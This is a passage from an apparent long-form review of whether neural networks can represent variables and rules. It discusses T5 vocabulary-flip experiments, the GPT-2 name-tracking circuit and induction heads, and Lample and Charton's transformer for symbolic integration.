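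The zero-shot column shows that T5 could learn the harder rule, or something close to it, when the letters didn't help. So the flip mostly measures which of two adequate rules a model adopts. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues partly agree, calling the failure unsurprising and describing the letters as a simple heuristic that T5 got stuck on. But they also list as a finding that T5 "struggles to learn abstract rules when associative heuristics are unavailable". The table suggests nearly the opposite, since T5 did well without such a heuristic in the zero-shot setting and badly in the flip, where it had one.

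Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already used a method for separating the two questions in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They first checked whether RoBERTa models could learn a grammatical feature by itself, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". They then fine-tuned the models on sentences where that feature and a superficial one, such as the presence of the word "the", always predicted the same label. Test sentences on which the two disagreed showed which feature the model had adopted. Models pretrained on up to a billion words could mostly detect the grammatical features but tended to rely on the superficial ones. Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, used the grammatical features with any regularity, and even it did not always do so. For one pair of features, ten counter-examples in 10,000 were enough for it to adopt the grammatical rule.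 RoBERTa is one of the two models in the withdrawn paper, so even without the coding error, a failure on flipped vocabularies would not have shown that the model lacked an ability.

A model seems to need more counter-examples when the intended rule is harder to detect. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, trained a small recurrent network on strings of ten numbers, where the presence of a 2 was a misleading cue. When the real rule was that the string contains a 1, it was enough for 0.1 per cent of the data to be counter-examples. When the rule was that the first number equals the last, the network kept failing even when counter-examples made up a large part of the data. They found the same tendency in T5, BERT and GPT-2 on English sentences, though they note that it is a correlation.

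That fits the order in which T5's tasks recovered. Telling a copy from a reversal usually takes one comparison, between the first letters of the two strings. A ten-letter palindrome requires five comparisons, always between the same positions. Repetition can involve any two of the ten positions, so there are 45 possible pairs. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues also point to the fixed positions, but say they cannot explain why copy/reverse detection recovered at 1 per cent and palindromes only at 10, which may be because palindromes require more comparisons.

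T5's below-chance scores on repetition detection with 10 per cent counter-examples look like the best evidence of a real inability, but T5 hardly learned the counter-examples in 20 passes through the fine-tuning data. In the appendix by Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues, T5 was right on 93 per cent of the fine-tuning strings with a repetition and 91 per cent of those without. A model that went by the letters alone would be right on 90 per cent. If T5 got all the ordinary examples right, it must have got 30 and 10 per cent of the counter-examples right (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93), which are exactly its test scores. So T5 did not learn the counter-examples and then fail to extend them to new strings. The same model scored 0.96 and 1.00 on repetition in the zero-shot setting.

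The size of the alphabet may matter too. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on the patterns ABA and ABB, the same two that Marcus played to infants. Each problem gives one complete example and the first two tokens of another, which the model has to finish. In the most biased version, every token appeared only as A or only as B during training, and the test reversed the roles. Models trained this way failed the reversed test with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed with larger vocabularies. T5 had 20 letters, so its failure under the flip may be due as much to the small alphabet as to a limitation of transformers.

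Even a reversed test has a loophole, however. Suppose "sun" and "cat" were always A in training, and "pen" and "owl" always B:

```
training:   sun pen pen,   cat owl  →  owl
test:       pen sun sun,   owl cat  →  cat
```

A model could divide the vocabulary into two groups and answer with whichever of the last two words belongs to the same group as the third word. This works in both lines because the reversal moves whole groups, and the model never represents "second position" or "B". Li and Webb's measurements inside the models are another reason for caution. When they shifted the activity at the third word from one pattern's average to the other's, 98 per cent of answers changed in models trained without bias, but almost none changed in fully biased models.

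A preference for familiar associations is still a practical weakness. In ordinary code, a variable called `count` nearly always holds a number, so a model that relies on the name to infer its type will usually be right, but it will be wrong when `count` holds a list.

### The missing premise

Section 4 of the T5 paper is the experiment, but its more lasting contribution is an argument about what any such experiment can show. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues set out the usual reasoning as follows:

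1. A rule R describes the task.
2. The model succeeds at the task.
3. The model would fail if it had not internalised R.
4. Therefore, the model has internalised R.

The conclusion does not follow without step 3. The paper raises a related doubt about transformers that integrate functions, since the symbols in their input and output need not be inside the model.

Arguments from failure have the same kind of gap. Inferring from a low score that a model lacks R assumes that a model with R would have succeeded. That assumption is doubtful under the flip, because a model capable of R could get full marks in fine-tuning without using R.

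Another possible explanation for the zero-shot success is that the letters k to t have embeddings similar to those of a to j, so what T5 learned about a to j carried over to k to t. The 2022 poster by Gröndahl and Guo calls this likely, but the later paper presents it only as a hypothesis. The paper also gives a toy example in which one letter has the vector (0, 1) and another has (1, 0). A model that compares two vectors entry by entry compares 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 whether it is checking the first letter against itself or the second against itself. The paper suggests that the model could therefore carry "these two are the same" over from one letter to the other without having a symbolic rule.

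This is not clearly a rival to the rule. Attention scores are dot products. With these vectors, (0, 1)·(0, 1) = 1 and (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1, while (0, 1)·(1, 0) = 0, so one fixed operation gives 1 when the letters match and 0 when they differ. A conventional processor also checks whether two bytes are equal by comparing their bits, and Marcus used bit-by-bit copying as his example of an operation over variables. Calling the comparison associative seems to be a matter of taste if it works for every token, but the objection stands if it works only for tokens that resemble the training letters. T5's results on ten new letters are not enough to tell which is true, because the new letters are all single lower-case letters like the old ones.

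Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues expected that settling the matter would take analysis of the algorithm as well as experiments on behaviour. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did some of that work on Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Given two complete examples of ABA or ABB made of randomly chosen tokens, the model finished a third correctly 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then built pairs of prompts in which the same token ended an example but played a different role:

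```
ABA:   sun pen sun
ABB:   pen sun sun
```

Yang and colleagues copied the output of certain early attention heads at the last "sun" from one prompt to the other, and the model's prediction shifted towards the other pattern. Because the token was the same in both prompts, the heads must have been carrying its role. In their account, early heads mark roles, heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads fetch the token that fills that role, which Yang and colleagues compare to dereferencing. This is much better evidence for a rule over variables than a score is, because it doesn't depend on step 3. However, the experiment covers two very simple patterns in one large model, and the tokens were all familiar from pretraining.

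### The text as memory

Under the flip without counter-examples, T5 was right about three times in four when it had to write a string, but almost never when it had to classify one. To explain this gap, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues propose that T5 used its input and output as an external memory.

To reverse "k l m", the decoder first attends to the last input position, whatever letter is there, and writes m. It then moves back one position at a time, writing l and then k. Each input position acts like a numbered memory cell, which the decoder reads by attending to it. The decoder writes by producing tokens, and it can also read what it has already written. On this view, the transformer is only the processor, and the symbolic system is the transformer and the text together. The text would be the tape that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing in neural networks. In classification, T5 has only one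 step and nowhere to write, so it has to do all the work internally.

A lack of external memory does not fully explain the gap. T5 also had just one step in the zero-shot classification tasks and scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on them, so a lack of external memory cannot be what made it fail at the same tasks under the flip. A simpler explanation is that the writing task contains the word "copy" or "reverse". Both that word and the letters predicted the right operation during fine-tuning, and the word is about as easy to detect as a letter. The classifiers had no such label and could rely only on an easy cue or a relation among letters. If so, T5 would follow the instruction in most cases and the letters in some, which could produce scores like 0.72 and 0.75.

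The idea that text can serve as memory has held up better than the evidence first offered for it. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) describes a computer in which a language model is the processor and a separate dictionary maps variable names to values. Only simple text matching connects the two, so that the computing power can't come from the connecting software. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the dictionary and used a Lag system, a machine that reads symbols at the front of a string and appends new ones at the end. With 2,027 rules, it can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Given a prompt they wrote, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The model's context has a maximum length, so it reads the string through a window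 that moves forward as the string grows. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) develops the same scheme, with the string serving as memory of any size.

A list of 2,027 fixed rules is a lookup table, so a processor that only associated inputs with outputs could apply it if it made no errors. Marcus's claim that prediction yields only associations could therefore be true of the network even if the network and the text it writes together bind variables. A model that has to output y immediately, without writing intermediate steps, could not bind variables this way.

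Models seem to use their own text in this way when it contains intermediate results. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply long numbers with written-out reasoning. Deleting all the words and keeping only the numbers and symbols did little harm. They then altered single numbers in the working. When they changed a carried digit in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as a program would if someone had overwritten the variable. But when multiplying 7967 by 1, the model ignored a changed carry and copied 7967. Shortcuts of this kind were the most common reason an altered number failed to have its expected effect.

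## How GPT-2 keeps track of names in a sentence

Marcus judged GPT-2 by the text it wrote, but its weights are public, so researchers can also trace how the network produces a single answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for GPT-2 small, the smallest version, which has a little over 100 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", and "John" is a distractor.

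On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues mostly report the *logit difference*, which is the gap between the raw scores (logits) the model gives the two names before it turns scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent, perhaps because it also requires the right name to outrank every other word.

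### The circuit

A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a task. Wang and colleagues found this one by working backwards from the output with a causal intervention they call path patching. They ran GPT-2 small on a sentence and on a version of it with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, but only along direct paths to a chosen component. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the component depended on information from that head.

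They ended up with 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it stood |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went", which also points back to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Fetch this information from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
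| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for subject, here John. These heads change the queries of the name movers so that the name movers attend mostly to Mary. The name movers then copy whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this copying by feeding the vectors of many names directly to the name movers. The input name was among the five highest-scoring output words in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The purpose of the negative name movers is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculate that they may make the model's predictions less confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

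### A pointer to the name

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the place where John's name first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing the heads' output with output from altered sentences. When the signal about the place was right but the signal about the name came from a random name, the logit difference was still 2.45. When the name was right but the place pointed to Mary, it fell to −0.99, so GPT-2 small now preferred John. A simple sum describes all six combinations they tried fairly well:

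logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name,

where each signal counts as 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The place matters more than twice as much as the name. A model that had only learned which words go together would have little use for such a signal, which works more like a pointer in a computer's memory.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the pointer encodes whether the repeated name had stood before or after "and". Wang and colleagues had expected it to encode mainly the distance between the two Johns. Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into a few active directions that are easier to interpret, and found directions that responded to the name's position relative to "and". They then tested the idea without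 the autoencoders by replacing the output of two attention layers at the second "John" with output from a sentence that had other names, extra opening text and a longer gap between the repeated names. 93 per cent of the logit difference survived, provided the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". When they only changed "and" to "alongside", 43 per cent survived.

So the pointer means something like "the name after *and*", whichever name that is. This resembles one of Smolensky's roles, with John as its filler, although the role depends heavily on the word *and*.

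Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, showed that the pointer works without any content from the sentence. They replaced the output of an S-inhibition head with different amounts of a single direction taken from that head's weights. The amount determined whether the main name mover avoided the first name or the second. They compared such pointers to binding IDs, vectors that mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together.

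The pointer can distinguish only a limited number of positions. In another of their tests, the prompt lists several objects and then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. The researchers could steer the name mover to different places in the list using just three directions from the S-inhibition heads. With about nine or ten objects, the regions of this three-dimensional space that corresponded to different places became small and fragmented. GPT-2 small got 64 per cent right with three objects, and 86 per cent when the researchers set the pointer to match the right answer's place. With eight objects, the same intervention raised accuracy only to about 51 per cent.

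### When both names repeat

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit lists the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. Although the circuit has a pointer and a copying operation, this procedure does not bind any name to the role of giver or receiver. It is simpler than working out who gave what to whom, and it happens to work for these sentences.

A method that rules out repeated names should fail if Mary's name also appears twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the milk, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. But a model that only ruled out repeated names would have ruled out both Mary and John, and GPT-2 small still got 77 per cent of the Mary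 cases right.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) looks for the reason. Its figure of about 89 per cent on similar sentences does not conflict with Wang's count of errors, because it is the average logit difference of 2.12 converted to a probability. The model used all 26 heads again, with extra connections from the second "Mary". One S-inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names, while two others strongly favoured John.

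Those two heads may be responding to the subject of "gave", or they may just favour the most recent name, since John is both in these sentences. The order of the names in the opening clause also affects the result, although it doesn't change who receives the drink. The logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. GPT-2 small seems to combine several cues that usually favour the same name.

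Nainani and colleagues also found a flaw in testing circuits by isolating them. When both names were repeated, the original circuit did better than the whole model. Researchers isolate a circuit by replacing all activity outside it with average activity, and here this removed the information that Mary's name was repeated too. Only the other name was still marked as repeated, which effectively identified it as the name to avoid.

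### How much the circuit explains

The isolated circuit recovers 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference on ordinary sentences, but this figure doesn't measure how much of GPT-2 small's behaviour Wang and colleagues explained. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. They also left the components that process each position by itself out of their analysis, although the model could not do the task when all such components after the first layer were disabled.

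The circuit is much worse at explaining GPT-2 small's mistakes than its correct answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the circuit made the same choice as the model in 99.5 per cent of the cases the model gets right, but in only 15 per cent of those it gets wrong. Errors tend to be close decisions, which a small disturbance can reverse, but the gap remained when they compared errors with equally close correct answers. Adding 63 head-position pairs to the circuit raised agreement on errors in new sentences from 14 to 75 per cent, with almost no loss of agreement on correct answers. The published circuit therefore omits much of what causes the model's errors, which matters for predicting when it will fail to track names.

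Other models solve the task in a similar way, but not with identical parts. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared the original GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of heads whose activity, when copied from another sentence, made the model give that sentence's answer. The set contained three heads in the original and two in each of the others. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found more similarity between models in the directions in their activity. Inverting selected directions reversed the answer in three sizes of GPT-2 and in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

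### Induction heads as a lookup table

The induction heads play a minor part in the name circuit, but they are the component of GPT-2 most relevant to variables. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and make the model more likely to predict it next. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads formed early in training in transformers of every size they examined, except those with only one layer.

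In the sequence `x 5 y 3 x`, an early head at the 5 records that the previous token was x. At the last x, the induction head searches for a position with that record, finds the 5 and copies it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the 5 and the last x initially share no information, so the search has to happen in a later layer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the record as the first token's value stored in a specific part of the residual stream. That part works as a "previous token" slot, which any token can fill. This is binding in a minimal sense, and following the record from x to 5 is a one-hop dereference.

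Marcus's recurrent network could not complete "a blicket is a", but the induction rule can, by copying the word that followed the earlier "a". If the tokeniser splits "blicket" into fragments, the induction head can copy them one after another.

Real code is harder. After `x = 5`, `y = 3` and `x =`, the current token is the equals sign, which occurs in every line, so an induction head has to match x and the equals sign together. GPT-2 small has a head that specialises in matching two tokens like this. Kissane and colleagues measured how much two of the model's induction heads attended to the token that the pattern predicts. When they changed the earlier of the two matching tokens, one head's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43.

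The basic rule goes wrong as soon as a program contains a second assignment or a chain:

| Sequence | What the rule retrieves | Value wanted |
|---|---|---|
| `x 5 y 3 x` | 5 | 5 |
| `x 5 x 7 x` | 5 and 7 | 7 |
| `x 5 y x y` | x | 5 |

In the second sequence, both values have the same record, "preceded by x". A head that also favours recent tokens would pick 7, but that preference would give the wrong answer for a variable that had copied x's old value. In the third sequence, the rule returns the name x instead of a number. To reach 5, a later layer would have to use x as a new query, which a single induction head does not do.

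Chuma and colleagues split Marcus's requirements for an operation over variables into three conditions. The operation must not depend on the variable's current value, it must do the same thing to every value, and its output must show which variable goes with which value. Induction heads come close to meeting the first two. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random sequences of 100 tokens, each sequence repeated once, and its induction heads found and copied the right tokens. Learned links between particular words could not produce this result. It is doubtful that induction heads meet the third condition, because their output contains the value but not the variable's name.

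GPT-2 therefore does more than associate, at least for tokens it knows from training. It has a very simple rule that works for arbitrary pairs of them. Larger models have other kinds of induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found heads that copy whole words by meaning, alongside those that copy single tokens. When the token-copying heads were disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. An arbitrary variable name has no meaning to paraphrase, so copying one probably depends on the token-copying heads. The heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B, which predict the next role in a pattern like ABA, are distinct from ordinary induction heads.

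### GPT-2 as a vector symbolic architecture

Smolensky's grids grow with each level of nesting. *Vector symbolic architectures* avoid this by storing everything in vectors of one fixed length. They use two main operations. *Bundling* adds vectors, and the sum remains similar to each of them. *Binding* combines a role and a filler into a new vector that resembles neither, and another operation can undo it. Knittel and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, argue that GPT-2 computes this way and that its layers use the two operations to communicate through the residual stream.

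The vectors only have to be *nearly* orthogonal (almost at right angles). This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so two random directions in it typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√768, or ±0.036. Suppose a model adds up *k* random vectors of length 1, then checks whether a particular vector is among them by taking its dot product with the sum. The result is about 1 if the vector is there and about 0 if it isn't, with an error of roughly √*k* × 0.036, which is 0.11 for ten vectors and 0.36 for a hundred. A model can therefore use far more than 768 directions, as long as few of them are active at once.

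Knittel and colleagues measured cosine similarities in GPT-2 small, and they call their results preliminary. The measurements fit their account but are weak evidence for it. One would expect cosines near zero from random directions too, and bundling is guaranteed in any transformer because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. Only the binding operation would distinguish GPT-2 from a model that adds up unrelated features, and showing that GPT-2 performs it requires interventions on the bound vectors.

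The name circuit is a better example. A previous-token head reads the vector for "John" and, at the next position, writes a different vector that in effect means "preceded by John". This is binding in the vector symbolic sense, and path patching showed that GPT-2 small's answers depend on it.

### Matching a colour to an object

None of these tasks requires GPT-2 to link an entity to an attribute. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested GPT-2 medium, the next size up, on a task that does. They first found that it has the same kind of name circuit and ranked the right name above the other every time. They then gave it descriptions of, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of the pencil. A worked example came first to show the format.

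GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time, when guessing among them would give 33 per cent. About 78 per cent of the most important heads were the same as in the name task. Some heads detected that "pencil" occurred twice, and others passed this information from the question to the heads that copy the answer. When the researchers blocked attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, so GPT-2 medium had been using some information about which colour belonged to which object.

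The inhibition heads did not help, because they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. The researchers raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent by adjusting four heads to act as they do in the name task. Much of that accuracy came from the intervention, but the result suggests that the model's errors came from selecting the colour, not from copying it.

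## Transformers trained to integrate functions

Researchers did not trace the name circuit in GPT-2 until 2022, so when Marcus published his essay, the strongest evidence against him came from a transformer trained on mathematical expressions instead of text. Lample and Charton trained it at Facebook AI Research to integrate functions (*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, 2019), and it solved more of their test problems than Mathematica, a commercial program for symbolic mathematics.

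Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative is the original. The integral of 2x, for example, is x² (plus any constant). Differentiation follows a few rules that always work, but integration has no such rules. Students learn tricks that may or may not help, and a full description of the Risch algorithm, the basis of modern integration software, takes more than 100 pages. A network trained only to predict the next token of the answer integrated functions well, which seemed to refute the claim that prediction yields only associations. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites the result as a success for deep learning without built-in symbolic methods, but notes that the comparison with Mathematica has caveats.

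### Formulas as sequences

A formula has the structure of a tree. Each operator or function sits above its arguments, and numbers and variables are at the ends of the branches. For 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) the tree is:

```
  +
 / \
2   ×
   / \
  3   +
     / \
    5   2
```

Lample and Charton turned each tree into a sequence using prefix notation, which puts every operator before its arguments, from left to right. Here it gives `+ 2 × 3 + 5 2`. This needs no parentheses because × always takes two arguments, which here are 3 and everything in `+ 5 2`. Since an argument can be a whole subtree, the transformer has to work out where the subtree ends.

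They built random formulas from x, the whole numbers from −5 to 5 (except 0), the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as log, sin and arcsin. Each formula had up to 15 operations, which allows about 10³⁴ formulas, far too many to memorise. They then made pairs of problems and answers in three ways, partly using SymPy, an algebra library for Python. The lengths in the table are averages, in tokens.

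| Method | How it makes a pair | Pairs | Problem length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Draw a random function and have SymPy integrate it, or discard it if SymPy fails | 20 million | 19 | 50 |
| Backward | Draw a random function and differentiate it, so that the derivative is the problem | 40 million | 70 | 21 |
| By parts | Derive a new integral from one already in the collection | 20 million | 18 | 26 |

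The third method uses the rule for integration by parts,

∫ F·g = F·G − ∫ f·G,

where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. Take F = x and G = sin x, so that f = 1 and g = cos x. If the collection already contains the integral of sin x, which is −cos x, the rule gives x·sin x + cos x as the integral of x·cos x.

Forward generation only yields problems that SymPy can already solve. Backward generation avoids this limit because differentiation always works, but it rarely produces a simple problem with a long answer. For instance, the integral of x³ sin x contains 15 operators, so it is very unlikely to be generated at random.

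The network was small, with 6 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and vectors of width 512. Larger models did no better. Like T5, it processed the whole problem and then generated an answer one token at a time. SymPy differentiated each answer and compared the result with the original function, so a correct answer counted in any equivalent form.

### The comparison with Mathematica

Given one guess at each of 5,000 new problems of each kind, the network solved 93.6 per cent of the forward integrals, 96.8 per cent of those generated using integration by parts and 98.4 per cent of the backward ones. Lample and Charton also trained the network on differential equations, which relate an unknown function y to its derivatives. One example is xy′ − y + x = 0, whose solution is y = x log(c/x) for any constant c. For second-order equations, which involve the derivative of the derivative, the network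 solved 43.0 per cent with one guess and 81.2 per cent with 50.

The extra guesses come from a *beam search*. With a beam of 50, the program keeps the 50 most promising partial answers after each token and extends only those. SymPy then checks the finished answers, and the problem counts as solved if any is correct. The 81.2 per cent is therefore the combined score of the network and SymPy. The next table shows how the extra guesses affect the comparison. Lample and Charton used 500 problems of each kind and gave Mathematica 30 seconds for each problem.

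| Problems | One guess | 10 guesses | 50 guesses | Mathematica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward integrals | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 84.0% |
| First-order equations | 81.2% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 77.2% |
| Second-order equations | 40.8% | 73.2% | 81.0% | 61.6% |

The beam size determines whether the transformer or Mathematica solves more second-order differential equations, but it hardly affects the comparison on integrals. The time limit hardly matters for integrals either. With three minutes per integral, Mathematica solved 84.6 per cent and timed out on another 1.6 per cent, so more time could have raised its score to 86.2 per cent at most.

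The choice of problems matters much more. All the integrals in the comparison came from the backward method, because a computer algebra system had by definition already solved the forward ones. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the work "an impressive accomplishment" but objected that very long expressions with much shorter integrals are a niche that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to care about. Mathematica also searches for solutions among many special functions that the network did not have to consider. Most complicated functions have no elementary integral, meaning one that can be written using ordinary functions. Mathematica would presumably give up on these or run out of time, while the network always gives an answer, which would be wrong.

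Checking by differentiation can catch such wrong answers, though Davis points out that this needs a powerful program for simplifying expressions. A network that applies rules to expressions it has never seen is a counter-example to Marcus, even if it doesn't beat Mathematica.

### A whole expression in place of a variable

One of Lample and Charton's examples looks like a clear case of this. Their model integrated the following function, while Mathematica and Matlab did not:

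```
            16x³ − 42x² + 2x
----------------------------------------
√(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1)
```

The answer is arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). If u is 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x², its derivative is 16x³ − 42x² + 2x, which is the numerator. The square of u is 16x⁸ − 112x⁷ + 204x⁶ − 28x⁵ + x⁴, so the expression under the root is 1 − u². The function is therefore u′/√(1 − u²), and its integral is arcsin(u).

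In this rule, u is the variable and the polynomial is its value. Solving the problem this way requires treating the polynomial as a single unit, even though it does not appear in the problem and its square appears only in expanded form. Mathematica did find the integral when Lample and Charton wrote the expression under the root as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)².

The model may have taken a shortcut, however. Integrating the numerator term by term gives u = 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x². A polynomial divided by the square root of another polynomial suggests arcsin or arcsinh, and the minus sign in −16x⁸ points to arcsin. A model that combined these clues would get the right answer without checking that the expression under the root is 1 − u². This shortcut would rarely cause errors on backward data, where such a fraction usually comes from differentiating an arcsin.

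A minimal pair could distinguish the two routes. Changing 28x⁵ to 27x⁵ makes arcsin(u) incorrect. The changed function almost certainly has no elementary integral, so the test could not measure accuracy, but a model that compares the numerator with the denominator should give arcsin(u) a much lower probability than it did for the original function. Lample and Charton did not run such a test.

Davis has a problem that would be harder to solve with surface clues:

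∫ (sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x))) dx

Since sin²u + cos²u = 1 for any u, the function equals 1 and its integral is x. Seeing this requires noticing that the sine and cosine have the same argument. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify problems first and so could not have solved this one. That is weak evidence about transformers in general, because Lample and Charton had simplified such sums to 1 when they cleaned the training data, so their model had no chance to learn the rule. Davis considers the gap easy to fix by running a simplifier before the network, but the simplifier would then be doing the binding.

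### One variable, always called x

Integrating these functions hardly requires binding, except where a letter like u stands for a whole expression. The x in these integrals stands for any number and never receives a value, so the model only has to carry it from the problem to the answer. In the four-line program, by contrast, the reader has to retrieve the value of x.

The integration results also can't show renaming invariance, since the integration data contain no variable other than x. Davis notes that nobody knew whether the model could integrate t with respect to t, and he was practically certain that it could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), whose integral is arctan(x/a)/a. He writes that on such problems it "falls far short of a high-school calculus student". Such failures would follow from Marcus's argument about untrained connections, because training never adjusted a vector for t or a.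 The differential equations contain several symbols, but in Lample and Charton's examples x, y and c always have the same roles.

A simple program could rename t to x before the network sees the problem and change it back afterwards, but this wouldn't work for the a in 1/(x² + a²), which needs a symbol of its own. Training on varied names might be enough. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) describes such a case. Several models trained to choose the order in which an algebra algorithm should process its variables had become biased towards one order, because it was best unusually often in their training data. In 2023 two teams swapped the variable names around to create balanced data. Models trained on the old data did poorly on the balanced problems, while models trained on the balanced data did well.

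In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (2019), Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues trained a recurrent network with attention to put polynomials into standard form, for example to turn (x*(x+1))+1 into x^2+x+1. Accuracy was 99.2 per cent with one variable, 97.4 with two and 88.2 with three. Confusion between names may not explain this drop, because polynomials in more variables are also more complicated. Fewer than 1 per cent of the wrong answers would have been right after renaming the variables, whereas between 18 and 64 per cent were wrong only in their constants. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the test problems were renamed copies of training problems, but removing them lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

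So keeping a few familiar names apart doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, at least for that network. Later experiments test this much more directly, using algebra problems whose symbols change meaning from one problem to the next.

### Learning integration or learning the data

A model that had learned to integrate should solve problems equally well regardless of how they were generated. Lample and Charton tested this by training models on different mixtures of data. The table gives the models' accuracy with 50 guesses.

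| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The backward-trained model failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. A student can integrate this by applying the rule for parts five times, which gives

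−x⁵ cos x + 5x⁴ sin x + 20x³ cos x − 60x² sin x − 120x cos x + 120 sin x.

The backward method would almost never generate these six terms with exactly these coefficients. In its data, answers are usually much shorter than problems, and Lample and Charton say the model learned this as a property of integration. They therefore attribute the failure to the data and argue that more varied data fixes it, as the last row of the table confirms. They also report that a model trained on forward data, which contains only problems that SymPy can solve, integrated some functions that SymPy could not.

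This explanation is good, but a rule such as ∫ u′/√(1 − u²) = arcsin(u) doesn't depend on the length of the answer, so a model that relies on length has learned something other than the rule, or something in addition to it. However, relying on a cue that always worked in training doesn't show that the model was unable to learn the rule, as with T5 and the flipped alphabets.

Davis suspected that the order of factors was another such cue. The derivative of f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors, and a given program will probably always write them in the same order. A model trained on that program's output might then have trouble with the other five orders. Davis could not test this because he did not have the model.

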